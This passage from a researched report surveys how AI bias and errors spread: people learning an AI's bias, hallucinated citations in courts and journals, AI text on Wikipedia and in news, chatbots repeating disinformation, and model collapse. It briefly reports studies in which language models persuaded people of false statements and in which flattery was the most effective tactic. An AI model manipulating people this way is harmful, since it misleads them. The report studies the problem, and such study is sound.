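A biased system can do harm even after people stop using it if they have learned its bias rather than only copied its answers. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people learn the bias. Participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw the answer of an AI that called 65% of the sets sad, although only half were. Because participants answered first, they couldn't copy the AI's answer for that set.

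Before meeting the AI, participants called 49.9% of the sets sad. In the last of six rounds with it, they called 61.4% sad in their own first answers. People who saw another person's answers instead showed no significant change, but those answers were less biased than the AI's. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, participants still learned some of the bias, but less than when they knew the answers came from an AI. The effect therefore seems to depend both on how biased the answers are and on whether people believe they came from an AI.

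The same paper tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, without instructing it to be biased. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. In the United States, 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a group that saw abstract patterns instead, choices did not change significantly.

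This is some of the best evidence that a stereotype in an ordinary product can affect the people who see it. But some participants may have taken the pictures as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, and the comparison group can't rule this out because it saw only patterns. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasted.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) found a similar effect after the AI's help had ended. Participants diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging which of two colours was more common in an image of cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most images but was wrong about all ten images with one mix of colours. In the first experiment, people with this advice misjudged an average of 2.2 of those ten, compared with 0.7 for people working alone. In a later experiment, people continued to make the AI's mistakes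 after the researchers took the advice away.

Warnings worked better in this image task than they did for writing assistants. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report that people picked up less of the bias when the researchers described the AI as 20% wrong instead of 80% correct. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who got the warning and used the AI still made more mistakes than people who worked alone. Warnings may have helped because people who doubted the AI's advice could look at the cells again, a check that isn't available to someone writing about the death penalty.

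### Influence that corrects, and influence that fades

An AI that changes minds can also make people better informed. Costello and colleagues (2024), cited by Jones and colleagues, found that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This fits the finding that models persuade best with facts and evidence, because believers often have specific claims that a well-informed model can answer. People can also learn accuracy from an AI in the same way they learn bias. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, again in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's.

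Chatbots have succeeded in debunking conspiracy theories, but the same method also works for falsehoods. Jones and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models were better than human participants at convincing people of both true and false statements. In their own experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and people who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted best. The debunking results are therefore a reason to want chatbots to be accurate, but they don't justify trusting a chatbot because it is persuasive.

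Much of the influence also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first experiment again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. Most of the other experiments measured opinions within minutes, so their results probably overstate any lasting change from a single exposure. Using the same assistant every day might renew the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

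The biggest uncertainty is how far the results apply to assistants that nobody has told to persuade. In the 2023 writing experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. Commercial assistants are far more even-handed in tests of political slant, so a single answer from one would probably have a much smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations outside a paid study. But their participants talked for seven turns on average when only two were required, which suggests at least some people find such conversations interesting.

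The neutral chatbot used by Fisher and colleagues is the closest of the chatbots in these tests to an ordinary assistant. On topics that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act, a US wildlife law from 1900, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The liberal chatbot had no additional effect. The neutral chatbot may have had a slant that its designers missed. People who had barely heard of the law may also have come to like it once they learned what it does, in which case an encyclopedia could have had the same effect. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that read about the topics without a chatbot.

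Slanted sources changed minds long before chatbots existed. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate by DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. That estimate concerns votes after years of exposure, so it can't be compared directly with a shift on a survey scale. Viewers can also learn a channel's reputation and choose another, whereas most people in the writing experiments did not realise that their assistant was biased.

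## False material in court filings, research papers, reference works and news

A false answer can outlast the conversation that produced it if someone copies it into a document that other people rely on. Some researchers measure how often this happens by looking for text that a model wrote, while others look for false statements. These methods can give very different results, because a scientist may use a chatbot to polish the English of a sound paper without introducing any errors, while a lawyer may copy a single invented case into a brief that is otherwise written without AI.

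Detectors of AI writing also make mistakes. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of the essays as AI-generated. Newer detectors make fewer such mistakes, but even a low error rate matters when AI text is rare. If 2% of articles are AI-written, and a detector catches them all but also flags 1% of the human-written ones, about a third of the articles it flags will be human work.

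Invented citations are easier to study because researchers can check whether the cited court case or journal article exists, no matter who wrote the citation.

### How an invented citation spreads

In early 2026, Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of his 2021 preprint (a paper posted without peer review), but it named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, did not lead to the preprint. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that the dental researchers had used ChatGPT to look for references. One of them said that the faulty citation came from a language model's suggestion and slipped in during drafting. Cabanac reported the error publicly in January, and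 the journal corrected it in March.

Another invented reference spread much further. Ben Williamson, who edits an education journal, received a manuscript that cited his 2021 article "Education governance and datafication". He had never written it, as he explains in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), though he had published in the journal named and worked on all of those topics. A later study, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, traced the reference through 137 papers and concluded that such citations recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. Nearly 30% of the cases were duplicates. Some authors may have copied the reference from an earlier paper, but a chatbot could also have generated the same combination twice, and the printed reference looks the same either way.

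Before chatbots existed, authors already copied references they had not read. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) describes a non-existent article, in a non-existent journal, that began as a sample in a publisher's formatting instructions and had collected almost 400 citations. In a survey of 94 researchers for *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 41.5% admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Once a reference invented by a chatbot has been published, other authors can therefore spread it by copying it unchecked.

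### Court filings

In the best-known legal case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, imposed a $5,000 fine on two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI.

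That figure comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from decisions. For a case to be included, a court must have found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough, though he makes some exceptions.

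About 60% of the cases involve people representing themselves and 40% involve lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Penalties vary with the person's conduct and the number of fabrications, ranging from a warning to fines, orders to pay the other side's costs and referral to a professional regulator. Corrected filings can also contain fabrications. In June 2026 Techdirt reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had submitted fake cases and then a corrected brief with more fake cases.

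Charlotin's count can't show how often filings contain fabrications, because it doesn't record how many filings had none. It also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, those that a judge handled without a written decision, and decisions he hasn't found. Counts with other rules give different totals. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a tracker of British cases by the barrister Matthew Lee, which includes both suspected and confirmed cases, reached 100 in October. Charlotin set out to learn whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts, and he now thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

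The recent trend is uncertain too. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the fall mainly to better AI tools. But some cases are added to the database late. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. Only 117 cases in the database dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. More late additions could shrink the decline.

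The rate of fabricated citations is hard to measure directly. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) checked the citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. Roughly 6% were defective in every year, with no spike after chatbots appeared. This doesn't show that fabricated cases are harmless or nonexistent. If chatbots added one invented case per 1,000 citations, the defective share would rise only from about 6% to 6.1%, a change that would be easy to miss. The study does show that human carelessness was already common and that software struggles to tell a hallucination from a typing error. Sobel, Liu and Park argue that courts should treat a bad citation the same way whoever or whatever produced it.

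Unlike most readers, a court has an opposing lawyer with a strong reason to look up every case that hurts their client, and the judge may look as well. This check works less well when both sides are overstretched or one side has no lawyer. Software could help. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which an AI agent based on GPT-5 searched legal databases and caught every non-existent citation and 84% of the citations that misrepresented what a real case said. Those figures don't include false alarms, which would determine how much work the tool created for a clerk.

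Once a court has acted on a fabricated citation, later readers are fairly likely to learn of it, but a fabrication that nobody challenges gets no warning. The main legal research services put a warning on decisions that mention hallucinated authority, and UNC Law Library found that Westlaw's appears within a day or two. Without such a warning, a hurried lawyer could find a fake case named in a genuine judgment and take it for a real one.

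### Research papers

In science, peer reviewers are usually best placed to catch a false reference, but they work unpaid and may have 40 or 50 references to check. In the *GhostCite* survey, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not inspect references thoroughly.

Several audits have measured hallucinated references in research papers. The largest, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched for each title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references can't be found this way because they contain errors or the databases don't cover them, so the team measured the failure rate before chatbots and counted only the increase since then as hallucinated.

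By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles, 0.39% on arXiv, a preprint site mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint site for social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, PubMed Central, arXiv, SSRN and the biology preprint site bioRxiv would together have gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, roughly 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Fields whose papers showed more signs of AI writing also tended to have more missing references, with a correlation of 0.44.

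A separate audit of biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, found the same upward trend but far fewer fabricated references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

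According to The Decoder, the *Lancet* audit found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% implies nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many, because papers in their biomedical sample had about 51 references each. Both teams looked for titles that appear in no major database, so the definition can't explain much of the gap. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suggested that the *Lancet* figure is lower partly because the team left out the roughly 23% of references that lacked a working identifier, where fakes are probably most common. Zhao and colleagues' method could overcount, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also count as hallucination.

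*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows that an automated check can greatly overcount fabricated citations. In January, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models pointed to no identifiable work. In November he replaced that version with a correction. His software had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray characters broke valid identifiers, and it had recovered no citations from 16 of the papers. When he used the papers' source files and checked the doubtful entries individually, the rate fell to 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012. None of the supposed phantoms that he could trace to the source files was fabricated.

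The 13 references that were actually fabricated were also hard to catch. Nine combined the subject of a genuine paper with invented authors and an altered title or journal. Two of those nine included the genuine paper's correct identifier, so a program that checked only the identifier would have accepted them. İlter's first automated pass marked only five of the 13 as likely fabrications.

Audits that end with a manual check are therefore more convincing, though they cover narrower fields. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading conferences on language technology. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, but after checking the references by hand, they judged that only 295 papers cited a non-existent work. Xu, Qiu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 flagged citations from conferences on AI and computer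 security. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, whose software ranked about 4,000 publications from five large publishers by how suspicious they looked. Of the 100 most suspicious, 65 had at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist, but in 22 the references were genuine.

| Audit | Publications | Earlier share with a non-existent reference | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
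| *Lancet* audit | Biomedical papers | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language-technology conferences | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| *GhostCite* | AI and security conferences | 0.89% (2020–2024 average) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | not measured | at least 1.6% (2025) |

The *GhostCite* baseline is much higher than the others and covers mostly years before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so some of these references must be human errors. Smaller errors were far more common. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* cites systematic reviews in which about one in four references in medical journals contained some error. Unlike a reference to a nonexistent paper, one with a misspelt author or a wrong page number would still let most readers find the source.

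Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit contained only one or two fabricated references, and that many of these were probably honest mistakes by people who hadn't checked a tool's output. One paper apparently had 18 fabricated references out of 30. The rate of fabrication was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is more worrying because doctors and other researchers read reviews instead of the original studies.

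Fabricated references also distort who gets credit. The real authors whom Zhao and colleagues could match to invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. If chatbots suggested many of these, they may be narrowing what researchers cite even when the references are real.

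Evidence on how well journals screen for fake references is mixed. The head of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop many of them. The editor of one political economy journal rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. But when Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. They also estimated that 78.8% of the hallucinated references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, who don't systematically check references. These findings are compatible if journals reject the worst manuscripts but rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept.

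Errors tend to go uncorrected after publication. At the time of the *Lancet* audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers. Two former medical journal editors want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the fake references and correct the rest. That seems more proportionate for a single stray reference in an introduction, but it requires someone to judge each case.

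A correction doesn't automatically reach someone who has already copied the reference. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. An author who looks up a doubtful reference may find such an entry and feel reassured. Topaz and colleagues want indexing services to attach warnings that travel with a reference, much as legal databases already do with court decisions.

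Better tools could prevent most invented references. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that an academic search assistant can copy the details of each reference from its database, so the model can't invent them. The assistant can still misdescribe what the paper found. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased use of real sources is the bigger problem. Claims that the cited source doesn't support don't show up in any of these audits, because the references themselves are real.

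### Wikipedia, newspapers and the web

No audit of this size exists for claims in encyclopedias or news, where a false sentence has no identifier to look up. Most studies instead use detectors to measure how much text is AI-written, so their results are subject to the detectors' limits.

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) tested English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 for AI-generated text. They set their detectors to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, and the detectors flagged more than 5% of the new ones, so up to a fifth of those flags could be mistakes. The flagged articles tended to be lower in quality, and many promoted a business or took one side of a controversy. But the study did not count factual errors, and people wrote self-promoting Wikipedia articles long before generative AI was available.

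In August 2025, the volunteers who edit the English Wikipedia agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual discussion if a model had evidently written it and no person had reviewed it. Evidence includes references that don't exist and leftover remarks from a chatbot to its user. This rule covers the most careless cases, but a volunteer would have to read the sources to spot a fluent article whose references are real but irrelevant. Deleting a page also doesn't remove copies on other websites.

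Newspaper readers often can't tell when AI was used to write an article. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers. It classed roughly 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers. Of 100 flagged articles that the researchers read, only five disclosed the use of AI. The 9% is not an error rate, because AI-generated articles, such as automated weather reports, can be accurate.

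In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist, although their supposed authors were real and famous. Isabel Allende, for example, had never written a novel called *Tidewater Dreams*. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and hadn't checked it. The list was part of a supplement that the paper had taken from an outside supplier and printed without review. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the supplement. Readers noticed the errors within days, and the *Sun-Times* removed the supplement from its digital edition but could not recall the printed copies.

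Readers are less likely to notice an invented person they have never heard of. In June 2026 Techdirt published a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about a site called News-USA Today. In two months the site had quoted five EFF experts who did not exist. EFF could spot them because it knows its own staff, but other readers would have had to look up each name.

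The best-known estimate for the web as a whole comes from the marketing company Graphite, which in 2025 ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public archive of web pages. About half of new articles were AI-generated by late 2024, and the share then levelled off. The detector wrongly flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT, which is too few to change the estimate much. The sample is a bigger limitation, because it included only articles and guides, and many news sites block the archive's software. Graphite also found that AI-generated articles rarely appear in Google's results, so they make up a smaller share of what people read than of what publishers post.

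Most of these pages have no editor, opposing lawyer or peer reviewer. A false claim stays online until the site's owner removes it, as the Tasmanian tour company did with its claim about hot springs. Until then, search assistants can cite it and later models can be trained on it. Visitors who read the page before its removal usually get no correction.

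## How errors and sameness can feed back into later models and sources

An AI's mistake or omission can affect later answers in four ways once it spreads beyond the conversation. An assistant's search can return a false page. AI answers can draw readers away from the sites that assistants rely on for facts. Developers can train new models on the output of old ones. And people who rely on AI may stop looking for the knowledge it leaves out.

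The evidence for these effects gets weaker in that order. Researchers have found commercial chatbots repeating false stories from the web. They have also measured lost traffic to websites, but know much less about whether people write less as a result. They have observed models degrading from training on their own output only in laboratory experiments, and a narrowing of human knowledge only in mathematical models and simulations.

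### Retrieval: when reliable pages are scarce

An assistant that searches the web depends on the pages it finds. If a false story is new or obscure, the sites that spread it may be the only ones that mention it. For example, few reliable pages would mention that Weldborough has no hot springs, so one AI-generated blog post could be the best match for a question about them.

Morgan Wack found that AI tools give false information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which fits this explanation. This is a correlation, and AI tools may get obscure stories wrong for other reasons too. But NPR reports that Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, so adding reliable pages probably helps.

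Assistants can also help when sources are scarce. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. An AI assistant found the Turkish article and explained it to him, which an ordinary English search would probably not have done.

The best-known dispute about retrieval concerns "Pravda", a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the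 time.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and two colleagues found far lower rates in an audit published later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Four chatbots repeated disinformation in about 5% of their answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers concluded that the references probably reflected a lack of reliable pages on the same subjects rather than successful manipulation.

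The two audits used different prompts, which could explain much of the gap. NewsGuard's prompts are based on known falsehoods, and some are leading or malicious. Its result also doesn't show that the chatbots got the claims from Pravda, because the network copies material available elsewhere. NewsGuard's general audit of August 2025 found a similar rate for false claims of all kinds, so chatbots don't seem unusually prone to repeating Pravda's.

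Flooding the web with millions of articles may therefore matter less than whether anyone has published a reliable account of the same event. People who ask a general question about the war in Ukraine will get an answer based on many good sources, but those who ask about an invented incident that only pro-Russian sites have described are at much greater risk of being misinformed.

### Sources: fewer visits to the sites that supply the facts

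Reliable pages could become scarcer if AI answers take away the readers who fund them. In their study of Google's AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Searches that ended without a click rose by 33%, and users were no more satisfied. Because the experiment was randomised, other changes in people's habits are unlikely to explain the result.

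Xu and colleagues also cite Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate that Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. That estimate does not come from a randomized experiment, so it depends more on how well the researchers chose their comparison.

The loss probably varies widely between sites. Overviews appear far more often for searches phrased as questions, so a site that answers questions has more to lose than one that people look up by name. In a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers, the median member's traffic from Google Search was 10% lower over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. The music site Stereogum blamed Overviews for a 70% loss of advertising revenue. The Planet D, a travel blog, closed after its traffic fell 90%. These are extreme cases, and a site's traffic can fall for other reasons.

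A lost click does no direct harm to a reader who already has the right answer, but it can do harm later if the site publishes less or stops checking its work. At least half of the pages that Overviews cited in Xu and colleagues' study carried display advertising, so a lost visit often means lost income. Wikipedia has no advertising, but its volunteer editors and donors come from its readers. The 15% estimate covers visits to articles and doesn't show whether people edit them less.

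The clearest evidence that people write less comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024 that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, so chatbots were replacing more than beginners' questions.

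Programming may be an unusual case, because chatbots are good at it and a programmer can test an answer by running the code. There is good evidence that news and reference works have lost visitors, but the effect of this loss on how much people write is still mostly an inference.

### Training: model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers train successive models on the output of earlier ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, in which models lose rare content, from a late stage, in which their output barely resembles the original data. The main cause is that each model learns from a limited sample of its predecessor's output. If something rare is missing from that sample, later models cannot recover it. Imperfect models and training methods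 add further errors.

A bell curve shows how this works. Draw 100 numbers from a curve with a variance of 1, fit a new curve to them, throw them away, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The simplest way to estimate the variance is to average the squared distances of the numbers from their own mean. But that mean is slightly closer to the numbers than the true mean is, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 99/100 on average. The errors multiply:

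expected variance after 100 fits = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100, and Shumailov and colleagues' theorem uses the corrected estimate. The expected variance then stays at 1, but the variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero. This happens because each fit multiplies the variance by a random factor, so equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. A variance that grows by 50% and then shrinks by 50% ends up at 75% of its original size. After 100 fits, the variance in a typical run has fallen to about 0.36, while a few runs with a very large variance keep the average at 1.

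The process is slow when samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the number of rounds a bell curve takes to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. They also prove that if a word appears m times in the original text, its chance of surviving k rounds is at least

1 − e^(−m/k)

A word that appears 100 times is almost certain to survive ten rounds, but the formula guarantees only about a 10% chance for a word that appears once.

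Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on text from Wikipedia. They trained each new generation of the model on the previous generation's output. When they gave the ninth generation a passage about medieval church towers, it continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In another test, they also trained each generation on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly.

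### Adding new data instead of replacing the old

The bell-curve example discards all the earlier data in each round. Developers don't have to do this, because old human writing remains available. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, errors increased. When the researchers added the output to the earlier data, errors stayed level or fell. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the earlier data with as much synthetic text as there was in the combined data, so the larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the improvement.

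GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it doesn't test how well models preserve the full range of human writing. The results for images were less reassuring. Even when the researchers kept all the data, errors slowly increased and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

In simple linear models, keeping all the data sets a limit on the damage. Each round adds a smaller error than the last, in proportion to

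1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

so the error never grows to more than about 1.64 times that of the first model. In practice, developers may train on only part of what has accumulated. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) simulated this by drawing a fixed-size sample from all the data in each round. The error seemed to level off at a higher value, but the simulation could not rule out continued slow growth.

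Keeping the old data also preserves most of the bell curve's variance. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that if the process starts with 100 real samples and keeps everything, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, compared with 37% when old data are discarded. If every new batch also contains some fixed share of real data, however small, the fitted curve eventually approaches the true one, even if nobody knows which samples are real. This can become very slow once more than half of each batch is synthetic.

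Rare content is more sensitive to the share of human text. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained 12 generations of a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and counted how many of the rarer words remained in the training text.

| Training text for each generation | Rare words left at the end |
|---|---|
| Previous model's output only | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
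| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% |
| Only output that a reference model rated most likely | 2% |

Developers filter training data to improve its quality, but the last row shows that filtering for typical wording can remove rare content faster than not filtering at all. Le also repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, starting from the original pretrained model in each generation. With no fresh text, 59% of the rare words remained after ten generations, compared with the 33% that sampling alone would have left. The pretrained model probably supplied some of the missing words.

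### What happens with realistic mixtures

Researchers disagree about the danger partly because they mean different things by model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some definitions count any increase in error as collapse, and others count only an increase without limit, so two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same graph. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a catastrophic decline is unlikely because real and synthetic data accumulate together. They do expect models to lose some rare content, but can't say how much or how fast.

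The most pessimistic result also depends on how collapse is defined. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. A model that stops improving isn't necessarily getting worse, so this is consistent with the experiments in which errors stayed level. Similarly, *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that accumulating data does not make models better from one round to the next.

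Some kinds of synthetic text help in training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbooks that a model had written from outlines were less useful, and models trained on a mixture with two-thirds textbooks did worse than those trained on ordinary web text, a pattern the researchers compare to model collapse. Rephrased pages probably did better because they keep the information people put into the originals. The study covered only one round of training, so it can't show what would happen over several generations.

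*It's All Training* (2026) goes further by using only synthetic text, generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its 600-million-parameter model trained on far less text than a similar-sized Qwen model and scored 0.7 points lower on open-ended questions and 4.7 points lower on multiple-choice ones. It did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. The method avoids repeated copying by returning to human-written text, so it still depends on Wikipedia's volunteers. According to the paper, some site owners now try to keep their pages out of training data, which could make fresh human text harder to get.

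AI text is reaching the places where developers collect data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with the lowest share on the most widely linked sites. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes collections of text in South Slavic languages, whose compilers checked the most common websites by hand. They removed 1% of the texts collected in 2021 and 2022, but about 15 times that share from the 2024 collection, and they think text generators are the likely cause. Their work also shows that people can remove some of the worst material before training.

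Even so, commercial models have kept improving, which is strong evidence against a general collapse so far. It is weaker evidence that models are retaining rare knowledge, because a model can improve on average while getting worse at an uncommon subject. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument that languages with little text and marginalised communities may suffer earlier and more severely. The same amount of synthetic text makes up a larger share of the total in a language in which people have written little.

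### Knowledge: when people stop finding things out

People can also lose rare knowledge even if models never get worse. Andrew Peterson calls this "knowledge collapse" in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024). His definition, quoted by Peter and colleagues, describes a progressive narrowing of the information available to people.

Peterson's model represents knowledge as a distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. People can explore the whole distribution at full cost or use a cheaper AI that returns only ideas from near the middle. What they find shapes what the public believes. People can learn that rare knowledge is worth the extra cost, but they may learn it too slowly. In the default simulation, a 20% discount on the AI option left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount did.

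That number describes the simulation and is not a forecast. It depends on how much rare knowledge the AI leaves out and how quickly people notice that this knowledge is valuable. The assumption that AI favours common ideas has some support, since nearly all the models that Wright and colleagues tested made less varied claims than a web search. But most model families in their study became more varied with each release, which would weaken the effect over time.

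Le uses Rogers' paradox, an idea from the study of cultural evolution, to connect the loss of human knowledge to model training. Suppose a right answer from an AI is worth 1, but a right answer people find themselves is worth only 0.8 because finding it takes effort. As long as the AI is right more than 80% of the time, people gain more on average by asking it, so more of them ask. Fewer people then produce the new knowledge the AI needs, and its accuracy falls until asking and finding out are equally worthwhile. At that point people are no better off than without AI. They can do better by checking the AI's answers and finding out for themselves when an answer fails.

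Fresh knowledge matters most when facts change, because even a perfect copy goes out of date. Le tested this by training a series of models on 2,000 fictional facts, some of which changed between generations. The faster the facts changed, the less accurate the models became and the more often they gave outdated answers. The assistants in Bali that recommended closed cafés made the same kind of error, though training on AI text may not have been the cause.

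In Rogers' paradox, the damage is limited because people go back to finding things out for themselves once the AI becomes too unreliable, but this requires them to notice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback followed an assistant that was always wrong as readily as one that was always right. If real users behave this way, an AI's accuracy could fall well below the point where they would be better off without it. The fall in activity on Stack Overflow fits the start of this process, in which people ask a model instead of one another, but it doesn't show that programmers now know less.

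## Whether information has become less reliable overall

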